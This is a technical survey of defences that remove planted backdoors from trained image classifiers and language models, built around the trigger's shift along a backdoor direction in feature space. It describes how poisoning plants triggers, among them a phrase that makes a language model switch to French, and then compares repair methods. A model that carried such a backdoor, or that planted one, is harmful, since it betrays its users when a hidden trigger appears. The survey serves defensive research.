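# Removing backdoors from trained models by closing the feature-space gap between triggered and clean inputs

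## How a backdoor separates triggered from clean inputs inside a network

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs correctly but assigns any photograph with a certain sticker to a class the attacker chose. A language model with a backdoor continues ordinary text normally but might, for example, switch to French after a certain phrase. Research on these attacks began to grow quickly in 2017, and much of the work on defence concerns models that have already been trained. For example, a company may have downloaded a model that it suspects or knows has a backdoor, and want to repair it rather than train a new one. Some repairs work on the features, the numbers a network computes between input and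 output. A trigger pushes these features in a roughly consistent direction, and the repairs either reduce the push or remove that direction from the features.

### How poisoned training plants a backdoor

Most attacks in this literature poison the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the recipe that later attacks follow. The attacker picks a random fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger on a copy of each, labels the copies with the target class (the class that the trigger should produce) and adds them to the training set. Training then runs as usual on an unchanged architecture. To reach a low error on both clean and poisoned images, the network has to learn to classify an image by its content unless the trigger is present.

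Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 pairings of a digit with a wrong target digit. The error on clean images was at most 0.17% higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. With traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified 90% of the stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

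*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) defines two measures of a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in the target class. A successful attack has a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of a model without a backdoor, so a buyer who tests the model on held-out clean data finds nothing wrong. The same test does reveal ordinary data poisoning, which aims to make a model worse overall. Besides poisoned training data, the paper lists tampered software libraries, outsourced training, pretrained models, collaborative training among many parties, and changes to the weights after deployment as ways to insert a backdoor.

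A backdoor trigger differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, by optimisation, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker computes an adversarial example after training, from the weak points of an existing model and usually for one input at a time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses an arbitrary trigger before training, and the same trigger normally works on any input. A universal adversarial patch falls between the two. It is a single pattern that fools a clean model on many inputs, and Gao and colleagues liken it to a "ghost" backdoor. An input that still produces the target class after a repair therefore does not alone prove that the backdoor has survived.

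### Trigger types

The trigger in *BadNets* is a patch that replaces a few pixels at a fixed place in the image, so it is easy to apply and fairly easy to spot.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger over the whole image instead. Their attack, now usually known as Blend, mixes a fixed pattern k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into the image x:

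π(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

With pixel values between 0 and 1, no pixel changes by more than α, so a small α gives a faint overlay. The attacker can use a faint overlay in the training images, which a person might inspect, and a stronger one after training, because the attack success rate (ASR) rises with α. In a face-recognition data set of around 600,000 images, 115 poisoned samples were enough for an ASR above 80%, and the attacker did not need to know the network's architecture or the rest of the data.

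A trigger can also be a slight warp of the image instead of an added pattern, as in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021). WaNet lays a coarse grid over the image (4 by 4 points in the experiments), gives each grid point a small random displacement, interpolates between the points to get a smooth displacement for every pixel, and clips the result so that no point falls outside the image. The warping field is the same for every image, but its effect on the pixels depends on the image's content. When the warped images were the only altered ones in training, networks tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode": besides the 10% of training images with the trigger warp, another 20% carry a perturbed version of the warp and keep their correct labels, so that the network learns this specific warp. On CIFAR-10, a standard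 set of small photographs in ten classes, the model reached 94.15% clean accuracy and an ASR of 99.55%. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones were wrong on 28% of the WaNet set, compared with at most 7.7% for four older attacks.

The same two researchers had removed the fixed pattern a few months earlier. In Nguyen and Tran (2020), *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, a generator network produces a different pattern for each image. The generator and classifier train together on three kinds of example: clean images with correct labels, images with their own pattern and the target label, and images with another image's pattern and correct labels. The loss also penalises the generator for giving different images similar patterns, because without this term the patterns collapse into one. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.32%, and the classifier still correctly labelled 88.16% of images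 carrying another image's pattern.

These figures come from attackers with full control of training, and later tests of repairs sometimes start from weaker backdoors. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) planted all four types in a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 and otherwise training normally. The ASR was 97.30% for BadNets, 83.98% for Blend, 88.32% for Input-Aware and 60.29% for WaNet. Lowering the ASR to 10% is therefore a smaller reduction for their WaNet model than for their BadNets model.

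*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) defines a trigger for a language model as a set of strings and a rule for inserting them into a prompt. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple case, eight fixed phrases of three rare words, each tied to a behaviour. "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" makes the model continue in French, "Toska Meraki Tartle" makes it write "MY NAME IS BOB", and the others produce behaviours such as writing in German, praising, complaining or using capitals. To plant the backdoors, the researchers cut ordinary web texts after 25 to 50 words, inserted a phrase, and followed it with the behaviour they wanted. Each backdoor appeared in 1% of the examples in each batch, or roughly 500 poisoned examples over 50 training steps of 1,024 sequences each.

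An attack on a larger data set needs a smaller share of poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs hardly depends on the size of the data set.

### What the defender has, and what counts as a repair

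The defender has the trained model's weights, and so can run any input through the model, read the activations at any layer and edit the parameters. The defender usually has a modest amount of clean data too. The defender does not have the original training set, including its poisoned examples, or any copy of the model from before the attack. Kim and colleagues work under these restrictions, but they assume that the defender knows the trigger and how to insert it.

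Much depends on that last assumption, yet Abad and colleagues accept that under realistic conditions a defender does not know which trigger an attacker used, if any. Sometimes a search can recover it. Neural Cleanse, an early detection method, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every clean image to a given class, and flags the class if that patch is abnormally small. This method suits BadNets, but Nguyen and Tran showed that it has little to find in the input-aware attack, because no single small pattern works on all images. To know the trigger in that attack, a defender would need the attacker's generator network, which is a much stronger requirement than knowing the shape of a fixed patch.

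A repair should lower the ASR without changing clean accuracy. How low the ASR should fall depends on the test. When Abad and colleagues tested the triggers on models without a backdoor, the ASR was at chance level: about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 0.5% on TinyImageNet (two hundred). An ASR of 10% on a ten-class task can therefore mean that the trigger has no effect. If the test leaves out images that already belong to the target class, a trigger with no effect gives an ASR near zero.

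A model with a low ASR may still misclassify triggered images in some other way. A third measure, recovered accuracy, is therefore the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measures for 33 backdoored vision transformers, which are networks that cut an image into tiles and process them much as a language model processes words. Before repair, the average ASR was 97.7%, recovered accuracy 2.1% and clean accuracy 82.8%. Even a perfect repair may leave recovered accuracy below clean accuracy, because the trigger covers or distorts part of the image.

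Text has no single correct label, so it needs different tests. Bouger and colleagues append a trigger to 1,000 unseen texts, let the model write 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), and check the result with a method suited to the behaviour: a language identifier for French and German, a search for the exact sentence, a check on upper or lower case, or a sentiment classifier for praise and complaint. The ASR is the share of texts that pass the check. Kim and colleagues replace recovered accuracy with a stricter goal. The repaired model should respond to a triggered prompt with the same probabilities as if the trigger were absent, and its responses to ordinary prompts should not change.

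### The backdoor direction

The layers of a network up to a chosen point form a feature extractor φ, which turns an input x into a vector φ(x), the features of x. The remaining layers turn these features into a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

To see how a trigger changes the features, Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of a traffic-sign network's last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered images, then took the difference. In these averages, three groups of neurons were active only with the trigger, and the rest did not change. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 and passed the network on to a user who retrained its final layers for Swedish signs, accuracy on triggered images fell from 61.6% to 45.1%, so a larger internal difference gave a stronger attack. Accuracy on clean images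 also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%, so the neurons were probably somewhat more active on clean inputs than the averages suggest.

A few neurons need not tell the whole story, and the usual summary is now a direction in the entire feature space. Abad and colleagues take clean images that the model classifies correctly, and the same images with the trigger. Let μ₀ be the mean feature vector of the clean images and μ₁ that of the triggered ones. The backdoor direction is the difference, scaled to length one:

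d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The separation is the distance between triggered and clean features along d. For an image x with triggered version x′, the trigger shifts the features by δ(x) = φ(x′) − φ(x), and the length of this shift along d is d · δ(x). Its average over the images is exactly ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖. According to Abad and colleagues, clean features vary little along d once genuine members of the target class are excluded, and the trigger shifts these features together. To check that d is related to the attack, they moved clean features along it and found that the target class's probability rose.

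Other researchers compute the direction slightly differently. Karayalçin and colleagues average the differences between each image and its triggered copy, which gives the same vector before scaling. Kim and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of a response, take the difference between triggered and ordinary examples, and subtract the part of it that points along the mean ordinary activation, so deleting the remaining direction doesn't change that mean. Their triggered and ordinary examples also differ in what the model is writing, so the direction presumably reflects both recognising the trigger and producing the behaviour.

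Every way of computing d requires triggered inputs and gives a result specific to one model, one layer and one trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore do not present their method as a practical defence.

### How the shift changes the score

At the last layer before the output, the score of the target class is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Call the vector of weights w, the target's readout. When the trigger moves the features by δ(x), the constant and the clean part of the sum stay the same, and the target score changes by

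w · δ(x)

The backdoor works to the extent that this product is large. The product splits into a part along d and a part at right angles to it:

w · δ(x) = (w · d)(d · δ(x)) + remainder

The first factor is the readout's sensitivity to the backdoor direction, and the second is the separation for this input. Abad and colleagues report that the target's readout has a large positive component along d, while the readouts of the other classes have only small ones. They expect the remainder to be small because two vectors in a high-dimensional space seldom line up by accident. This is plausible but not certain, since training shapes both vectors and they may not behave like random ones. For the average, however, the result follows from the definition of d. The parts of the shifts at right angles to d cancel out over the images used to estimate it, so the average rise in the target score over those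 images is exactly the sensitivity times the average separation. The remainder can still matter for single images, and it can be larger when the trigger differs from image to image.

The prediction depends on the gap between the target's score and the highest competing score, so a trigger can also change the prediction by lowering the competing score. Replacing w with the difference between the two readouts accounts for this. The formula is exact only at the last layer. At earlier layers, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so the product is an approximation that holds for small shifts. Language models are more complicated because the readout scores every possible next token, and "continue in French" raises many of those scores.

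The formula leaves a defender three places to act:

- Shrink the shift, by retraining the network until triggered inputs have nearly the same features as clean ones.
- Remove the readout's sensitivity, by changing w so that w · d is zero.
- Stop the network from writing along d in the first place.

In transformers, the architecture of language models and vision transformers, each layer writes to a running sum called the residual stream. It adds two vectors, one from its attention part and one from its feed-forward part. Each vector is the output of a weight matrix. Weight orthogonalisation edits these matrices so that their outputs have no component along the direction d. This also removes anything useful that the network had stored along that direction.

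An example with three features shows how the options differ. A clean image has features (1, 0, 0), and the trigger adds 4 along the second axis, so d is the second axis. The target's readout is (0.2, 1.5, 1.2) and the true class's readout is (5, 0, 0), with no constants. The true class always scores 5 because no pattern in the example, including the trigger, changes the first feature.

| Model | Pattern in the image | Features | Target score | Winner |
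|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | none | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | true class |
| Backdoored | the trigger | (1, 4, 0) | 6.2 | target |
| Trigger's shift cut to 0.5 | the trigger | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.95 | true class |
| Trigger's shift cut to 0.5 | another pattern that adds 4 on the second axis | (1, 4, 0) | 6.2 | target |
| Second axis deleted | either of these patterns | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | true class |
| Second axis deleted | a pattern that adds 5 on the third axis | (1, 0, 5) | 6.2 | target |

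Cutting the shift from 4 to 0.5 stops the trigger, as would any shift below 3.2, since 0.2 + 1.5 × 3.2 = 5. But this repair changes only where the network puts images with this trigger. The readout still has a weight of 1.5 on the second axis, so a different pattern that moves the features by 4 along that axis still produces the target class. Deleting the axis blocks every such pattern, but the readout also has a weight of 1.2 on the third axis, where a shift of 5 brings the target score back to 6.2. An estimate of d from the original trigger can't reveal this, because the trigger never moved the features along the third axis. A pattern that does might belong to a second backdoor, or it might be an adversarial example unrelated to any backdoor.

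### Three meanings of "generalises"

Papers on repairs often claim that a method or its effect generalises, and the word covers three different results.

Karayalçin and colleagues test whether a method works when the defender reapplies it to other models with other trigger types. They estimate a new direction for every model from that model's own trigger, across several attacks and three data sets. Success means that the method does not depend on some peculiarity of patches or of CIFAR-10. It does not show that the method works on unknown triggers, since each run begins with full knowledge of the trigger.

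Another test is whether a repair that used one trigger also stops alternative triggers, which are changes to the input that look unlike the original trigger but produce the same target output, supposedly through the same backdoor. The pattern in the fourth row of the table is an example. A method can pass the previous test on every trigger type and fail this one each time. This would happen if the method that cuts the shift did so reliably for every known trigger but left the readout unchanged. Abad and colleagues define an alternative trigger by where its features end up, and the region they name contains every feature vector that the classifier assigns to the target class, so the pattern on the third axis would qualify too. Showing that a pattern uses the backdoor requires further evidence about the path its features follow.

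Finally, removing one backdoor can weaken others planted separately, with their own triggers and target behaviours. Bouger and colleagues study this cross-backdoor transfer in language models by training a model to ignore one of their eight trigger phrases and then measuring the ASR of the other seven. The formula gives no reason to expect this transfer, because each backdoor has its own shift and readouts. Repairing one affects another only if the two share directions or parts of the network.

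## Fine-tuning image classifiers until the known trigger stops working

Fine-tuning means training a finished network for a little longer, usually on a small data set. Fine-tuning on clean images alone often leaves a backdoor in place, because the backdoor hardly affects those images and so produces little error for the training to correct. Researchers have therefore tried to modify fine-tuning so that it also removes the backdoor. Trigger-aware unlearning adds correctly labeled images containing the trigger. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), Feature Shift Tuning, BAN and Logit-Margin Repulsion (LMR) train only on clean images and use the trigger only afterwards, to measure the attack success rate (ASR).

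None of the five losses contains a term for separation along the backdoor direction d. If the separation shrinks, that is a side effect of training the network's predictions, attention maps, classifier weights or scores.

### Correct labels on triggered images

Trigger-aware unlearning reverses the poisoning. The defender stamps the known trigger on clean images, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes on these images together with ordinary ones. In its simplest form, the loss for an image x with label y and triggered version x′ is

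L = CE(f(x), y) + CE(f(x′), y)

where CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network f gives the correct class.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested this repair as a baseline for their own method, using a small convolutional network and 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Against a BadNets patch, it reduced the ASR from 100% to 3.91%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.65% to 82.14%. When the defender first had to reconstruct the trigger with a generative model, the ASR after repair was 4.96%.

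The same repair did worse against a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds a patch and adversarial noise to the poisoned images but leaves their labels correct. The ASR fell from 99.21% to 25.23% with the original trigger and to 31.23% with a reconstructed one. Li and colleagues take this to mean that correct labels are enough to remove a backdoor carried by a few neurons, but not one that combines a patch with complex noise. This is a conjecture based on two attacks, and the comparison reports only ASR and clean accuracy, so it does not show what happened to the features.

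### Why the readout can stay sensitive to d

The score formula shows how this training can succeed on one trigger and still leave the later weights as they were. With w_t and w_y for the readouts of the target class and the true class, and δ(x) again for the trigger's shift, the gap between the two scores on the triggered image is

gap(x′) = gap(x) + (w_t − w_y) · δ(x)

As before, the last term is roughly sensitivity times shift when most of the shift lies along d. Training with correct labels has to make the whole gap negative. Halving the sensitivity lowers the gap by the same amount as halving the shift, so both have the same effect on the loss.

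The training also loses its grip on the readout as soon as the trigger stops working. For a triggered image from another class, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to w_t is p_t φ(x′), where p_t is the probability of the target class and φ(x′) the features. Along d, this comes to

p_t (d · φ(x′))

In the three-feature example of the previous section, the backdoored model gives a triggered image a target score of 6.2 and a true-class score of 5. With only these two classes, p_t is 0.77, and the derivative along d is 0.77 × 4, or about 3.1. Once the network has cut the shift from 4 to 0.5, the target score is 0.95, p_t is 0.017, and the derivative is 0.0086, about 360 times smaller. The readout's weight on that axis is still 1.5, but so little error remains that training barely changes it.

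Abad and colleagues write the target's readout as w_t = ŵ_t + v_t d, where ŵ_t is perpendicular to d and v_t is the sensitivity. The correct-label loss has no term for v_t, and they still found alternative triggers that worked after unlearning, NAD and BAN.

This argument describes only a possible outcome. Fine-tuning usually changes the feature extractor and the readout together, so v_t may well fall too. If a defender froze the extractor, the shift could not change, so the sensitivity would have to change for the trigger to stop working. Checking v_t after a repair is also difficult. Fine-tuning changes the feature space, so the old d may no longer match the direction in which the trigger moves the features. If the trigger now barely moves them, a new d would have to be computed from a small leftover difference.

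### Copying a teacher's attention maps

NAD was an early attempt to do better than plain fine-tuning without knowing the trigger. It borrows from knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The procedure of Li and colleagues has two steps:

- Fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on a few clean images. This copy is the teacher, and its weights then stay fixed.
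- Fine-tune the original backdoored model, the student, on the same images, with an extra penalty when its attention maps differ from the teacher's.

An attention map records how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of activations. NAD squares the activations and adds them up over the channels, which leaves one number per position. With A_T and A_S for the maps of the teacher and student, the loss is

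L = CE(f(x), y) + β Σ ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

where the sum runs over three depths in the network and β sets the strength of the penalty.

With 5% of the training data, NAD lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while plain fine-tuning lowered it to 37.36%. NAD also reduced clean accuracy from 83.50% to 80.83%. It was much less effective with 1% of the data, which left the average ASR at 35.93%. Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, but they suggest that a defender without the trigger could raise β until clean accuracy drops too far.

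The penalty compares two networks on the same clean image, never a triggered image with a clean one, so any change in the separation between triggered and clean inputs is a side effect. The classifier weights change only through ordinary training. The method's success is rather surprising given one of the paper's own tests, in which the student copied the teacher's raw activations instead of the attention maps. The attack success rate against BadNets stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% for attention maps. This failure makes sense because neurons that respond to the trigger barely activate on clean images, so the two networks already agree there. Li and colleagues argue that an attention map mixes these neurons with ordinary ones, so they receive a training signal even when they are inactive. This can't be the full explanation, because the derivative of a squared activation is zero when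 the activation is zero.

The paper shows attention and activation maps from inside the network. In a backdoored model, the maps highlight the corner with the patch, and after NAD they mostly do not. This suggests that the network responds less to the trigger, but Li and colleagues did not measure the distance between triggered and clean features.

Later tests of NAD were less favourable. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022), Xia, Wang and colleagues judged the remaining ASR "non-negligible" and proposed also matching the relations between several kinds of attention map. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (CVPR 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues retested NAD on nine attacks with less clean data. Its average ASR was 23.15%, ranging from 1.44% for BadNets to 91.73% for DFST, which plants its backdoor in the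 deep features.

### Moving the classifier away from its old weights

Li and colleagues had poisoned between 5% and 10% of the training images. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that the success of fine-tuning depends heavily on this share. At poisoning rates of 10% or more, retraining only the final linear layer on clean images brought the ASR below 5%. At 1% and 0.5%, the average ASR over four attacks was 89.94% before this retraining and 90.91% after it. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered it only to 74.36%.

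Min and colleagues looked for the reason in t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional features as points on a plane and tend to keep neighbours together. For a Blend attack with 10% poisoning, the triggered images formed a separate cluster. With 1% poisoning, they were mixed in with clean images of the target class, and a new linear layer could not easily separate the two. The researchers concluded that a repair has to shift the features as well as change the linear layer.

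Feature Shift Tuning does this through the classifier. It replaces the final layer's weights with random ones and then trains the whole network on clean images with the loss

L = CE(f(x), y) + α ⟨w, w_old⟩

Here w is all the new classifier weights, w_old is the backdoored ones, and the angle brackets denote their inner product, which is large when the two point the same way. After each step the method rescales w to the length of w_old, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without limit by making w longer.

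This loss acts on the readout directly. In the notation of Abad and colleagues, the target class's share of the penalty is

w_t · w_old,t = w_t · ŵ_t + v_t (w_t · d)

Since v_t is large in a backdoored model, the penalty pushes down the new readout's sensitivity to the old d, even though the defender does not know d. It also pushes against everything useful in the old readout, so the extractor has to compensate by producing different features. Min and colleagues describe this as the purpose of the penalty, with the old classifier weights standing in for backdoor features that a defender can't compute without the trigger.

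Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 for ten passes over 2% of the training data cut the average attack success rate (ASR) across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate from 87.81% to 0.52%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.06% to 93.07%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR fell to 0.19%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 85.22% to 79.67%, even with 5% of the data.

Min and colleagues wanted triggered images to lie far from the target class's clean images, and their plots after the repair show such a gap. This distance differs from separation as defined here, because a triggered picture of a dog can be far from the target class and still be far from clean pictures of dogs. The plots do not give distances to scale, and the paper's two measures, ASR and clean accuracy, do not show whether the model recognises the dog in the triggered picture.

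### Training under noise on the neurons

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses noise inside the network as a substitute for the trigger. It multiplies the weights and bias of every neuron by a factor close to one (between 0.7 and 1.3 on CIFAR-10), choosing the factors that most increase the error on clean images. In a clean model, the resulting errors are spread over the classes, but in a backdoored model, many clean images are classified as the target class, because changing the neurons that carry the backdoor is an easy way to cause mistakes. BAN uses this difference first to detect a backdoor and then to remove it.

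The removal step fine-tunes with the loss

L = CE(f(x), y) + λ CE(f_noise(x), y)

where f_noise is the same network with the noise and λ is 0.5. The network must give the correct class even when the noise pushes clean images towards the target. It can learn this by letting the noise move the features less, or by making the readout less sensitive to the movement. The loss contains only these two classification errors, so it fixes neither the separation nor the sensitivity.

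Xu and colleagues used 5% of the training data and 25 passes over it. On CIFAR-10, BAN reduced the average ASR over five attacks from 99.32% to 2.21%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.80% to 92.43%. Plain fine-tuning with the same settings left an average ASR of 38.76%, nearly all of it from BadNets (87.81%) and Blend (99.99%), which BAN reduced to 1.97% and 4.10%. Plain fine-tuning already reduced WaNet to 1.10% and the input-aware attack to 0.46%, so the noise in BAN was most useful against the older and simpler triggers.

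Other settings were harder for BAN. In a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, Blend still had an ASR of 26.20% after BAN. Against an attack designed to hide the difference between triggered and clean features, BAN left an ASR of 10.24%, and clean accuracy fell by almost four points. Xu and colleagues plotted features under increasing noise to explain the detection step, but they report only ASR and clean accuracy for the repaired models, so a smaller separation between triggered and clean features can at most be inferred from the low ASR.

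### Widening the margin on clean images

LMR, by Yang and colleagues, works on the scores and needs far less clean data. The defender first finds the attacker's target class by training a copy of the model to do badly on a small batch of clean images until its accuracy is near chance. Ordinary knowledge fades quickly and the backdoor much less, so the defender suspects the class with the highest average log-probability. This picked the right class every time in the researchers' tests.

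The repair then has two phases. Let z_j be the score of class j and c the suspected backdoor class. Phase 1 trains the network on clean images with three terms:

- Cross-entropy, but only for images that do not belong to class c, so that training does not strengthen that class.
- A backdoor margin, max(0, z_c − max_{j≠c} z_j + m₁), for the same images. It is zero once the score of class c lies at least m₁ below the highest other score. The standard value of m₁ is 3.
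- A general margin, max(0, max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y + 0.5), which keeps the true class y ahead of its closest competitor.

Phase 2 of LMR edits the readout directly. It compares the final layer's weights for class c before and after phase 1, finds the features whose weights changed most, and sets the weights on those features to zero for every class. These weights stay at zero while a short round of ordinary fine-tuning restores the model's accuracy on class c. The edit removes single features rather than the direction d, which the defender does not know.

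On CIFAR-10, with 1% clean data, the average ASR over nine attacks fell from 96.80% to 0.53%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.55% to 95.03%. On a twelve-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR fell from 94.18% to 0.68%, and clean accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point. The paper is inconsistent about where the 1% comes from. In the threat model it comes from the training set, which would be 500 CIFAR-10 images, but in the experimental set-up it comes from the test set, which would be 100. With only ten images, the ASR was about 0.5% for BadNets and for LIRA, an attack with an invisible trigger. These are the strongest figures here, although Yang and colleagues did not compare LMR with BAN or Feature Shift Tuning.

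They did test the terms separately against BadNets, with 0.6% clean data and a learning rate low enough that cross-entropy alone would fail.

| Loss in phase 1 | ASR, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ASR, vision transformer on ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98.92% | 99.82% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 92.70% | 93.09% |
| Selective cross-entropy, backdoor margin of 1 | 69.57% | 83.82% |
| Selective cross-entropy, backdoor margin of 2 | 42.77% | 21.36% |
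| Selective cross-entropy, backdoor margin of 5 | 35.97% | 2.91% |
| Selective cross-entropy, backdoor margin of 10 | 4.84% | 3.36% |
| Selective cross-entropy, general margin only | 9.83% | 64.91% |
| All terms, backdoor margin of 10 | 0.69% | 0.91% |

A wider backdoor margin usually helps, as the researchers expected. But on the ResNet-18, the general margin, which does not single out the backdoor class, did better than a backdoor margin of 5.

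### Whether the shift itself shrinks

The supplement to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* explains the method with the same score formula as above. If b is the strongest other class on the clean image, a trigger can raise class c relative to its competitors by at most

(w_c − w_b) · δ(x) ≤ ‖w_c − w_b‖ ‖δ(x)‖

If class c is behind by more than this bound on every clean image, the trigger can't close the gap. A defender without the trigger doesn't know δ(x), so they can't compute the bound. The value of 3 comes from experience.

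The supplement's plots suggest that the margin only partly explains how the repair works. In the backdoored model, the score of class c on clean images is typically already 6 to 8 below the highest score, more than the 3 that the loss requires. For such an image, the backdoor margin is zero from the start, yet adding the trigger still makes c the highest-scoring class, so the repair must also reduce the trigger's effect on the scores.

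Yang and colleagues tracked this push during the repair, which none of the other four methods' tests did. For each image, they plotted the trigger's actual effect on the margin against ‖w_c − w_b‖ ‖δ(x)‖, the largest effect possible for a shift of that length. Before the repair, the two were nearly equal, so the trigger moved the features almost exactly in the direction that favours class c. After phase 1, the largest possible effect was smaller, and the actual effect was a smaller fraction of it. The researchers attribute this to a shorter shift that also points less towards class c, although the loss has no term for either. The change in direction is clear from the plots, but the shorter shift is less certain, because a smaller readout difference, ‖w_c − w_b‖, would also lower the largest possible effect. The supplement does not include the average shift length before and after the repair,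 or a measurement of the shift along d.

An ASR below 1% does not necessarily mean that a model treats triggered and clean images alike, so recovered accuracy is another useful check. For BadNets on a vision transformer, recovered accuracy rose from 8.50% to 94.00%, slightly above the clean accuracy of 93.75%. For Blend on the same architecture, the ASR fell to 0.91%, but recovered accuracy reached only 67.58%, compared with a clean accuracy of 94.00%. The overlay itself may account for some of this difference.

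### Tests of later reactivation

Some attackers plant conditional backdoors, which stay dormant until the user compresses the model, either by rounding its weights to fewer bits (quantisation) or by deleting some of them (pruning). Yang and colleagues repaired such models with LMR before compressing them. After 8-bit quantisation, the ASR was 0.47%, compared with 99.73% without the repair. After half of the channels were pruned, it was 1.54%, compared with 99.99%.

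The protection was weaker in a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, than in a ResNet-18. The repair used 2% of the training data, and another 10% guided the pruning. The ResNet-18's attack success rate stayed below 2% at every pruning rate from 20% to 60%, while the VGG-16's rose to 5.02% at 50% and 12.93% at 60%. The repair had also lowered the VGG-16's clean accuracy from 87.73% to 80.29% before any pruning.

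Yang and colleagues also claim that LMR prevents the backdoor from returning during later training. Their evidence is that the ASR stays low through phase 2, when the model trains on clean images for about 20 more passes. Those images never contain the trigger, so this is a much milder test than retraining the repaired model on a few poisoned examples.

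## Closing the gap when the trigger is unknown

Two methods published in 2025 estimate where the trigger moves the features, which none of the clean-data repairs above does. Each takes a suspected target class and some clean images, estimates the trigger's shift from these alone, and fine-tunes the network against the estimate. By contrast, FIRE, a method in the next section, needs both triggered and clean samples, though not in matching pairs. For language models, researchers have also tried to recover the trigger phrase itself.

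In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) had already moved the search for a trigger from pixels to features. They observed that even warps and image-specific patterns, which Neural Cleanse misses, bring a small set of neurons to nearly the same values in every image they are applied to. Their method, FeatureRE, trains a network that alters images, together with a mask over the features. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the mask may cover only about 5% of the features, and the masked features must vary little between images and produce the target class. To repair the model, FeatureRE flips the sign of the masked activations without changing the weights. With ten clean images per class, it lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) over five combinations of data set and attack from 96.76% to 0.26%, with almost no loss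 of clean accuracy. It also distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an average accuracy of 93%, but this fell to 65% when the attacker trained the model to mix trigger features with ordinary ones. Since clean models can have universal adversarial patterns, the paper's appendix adds a separate test to tell these from planted triggers.

### A direction from class averages

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, estimate the shift from the positions of the classes in feature space. Their method, PGBD, computes a prototype P_c for each class c, which is roughly the average of the features of its clean images at the last convolutional layer. (In the experiments, it is the mean of three cluster centres.) The estimated shift for class c is the vector from its prototype to that of the target class t:

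V_c = P_t − P_c

A defender who doesn't know t can use Neural Cleanse to find it. Amula and colleagues consider the class that Neural Cleanse identifies reliable even when the patch it reconstructs is wrong, but this reliability is doubtful for the input-aware attack.

V_c points from one class to another and depends only on clean images, so a model without a backdoor has such vectors too. PGBD assumes that the trigger pushes images in the same direction, though not necessarily all the way to the clean images of the target class. To check this on a ResNet-18, the researchers compared V_c with the true shift, which runs from P_c to the average of the triggered images from class c. They describe the average cosine similarity as high in the later layers and the match in the last layer as very good, but they show it only in a bar chart, without exact values.

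The exact value matters because the backdoor direction d is a single vector for all images, whereas V_c has a different direction for each class. If ten prototypes are all equally far apart, no single shift can have an average cosine above 0.75 with the nine vectors V_c. A value well above 0.75 would suggest that the trigger moves the features of a dog differently from those of a ship, in which case d would capture only what the shifts have in common.

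### What the PGBD loss measures

PGBD fine-tunes the model on clean images for 35 passes. For an image x of class c, with features φ(x), the loss is

L_p = ‖φ(x) − P_c‖²

L_s = cos(∇L_p, V_c)

L = CE(f(x), c) + λL_s

where λ is normally 10. The gradient of L_p with respect to the features is 2(φ(x) − P_c). L_s is therefore the cosine of the angle between two vectors that start at the class prototype, one to the image and one to the target class.

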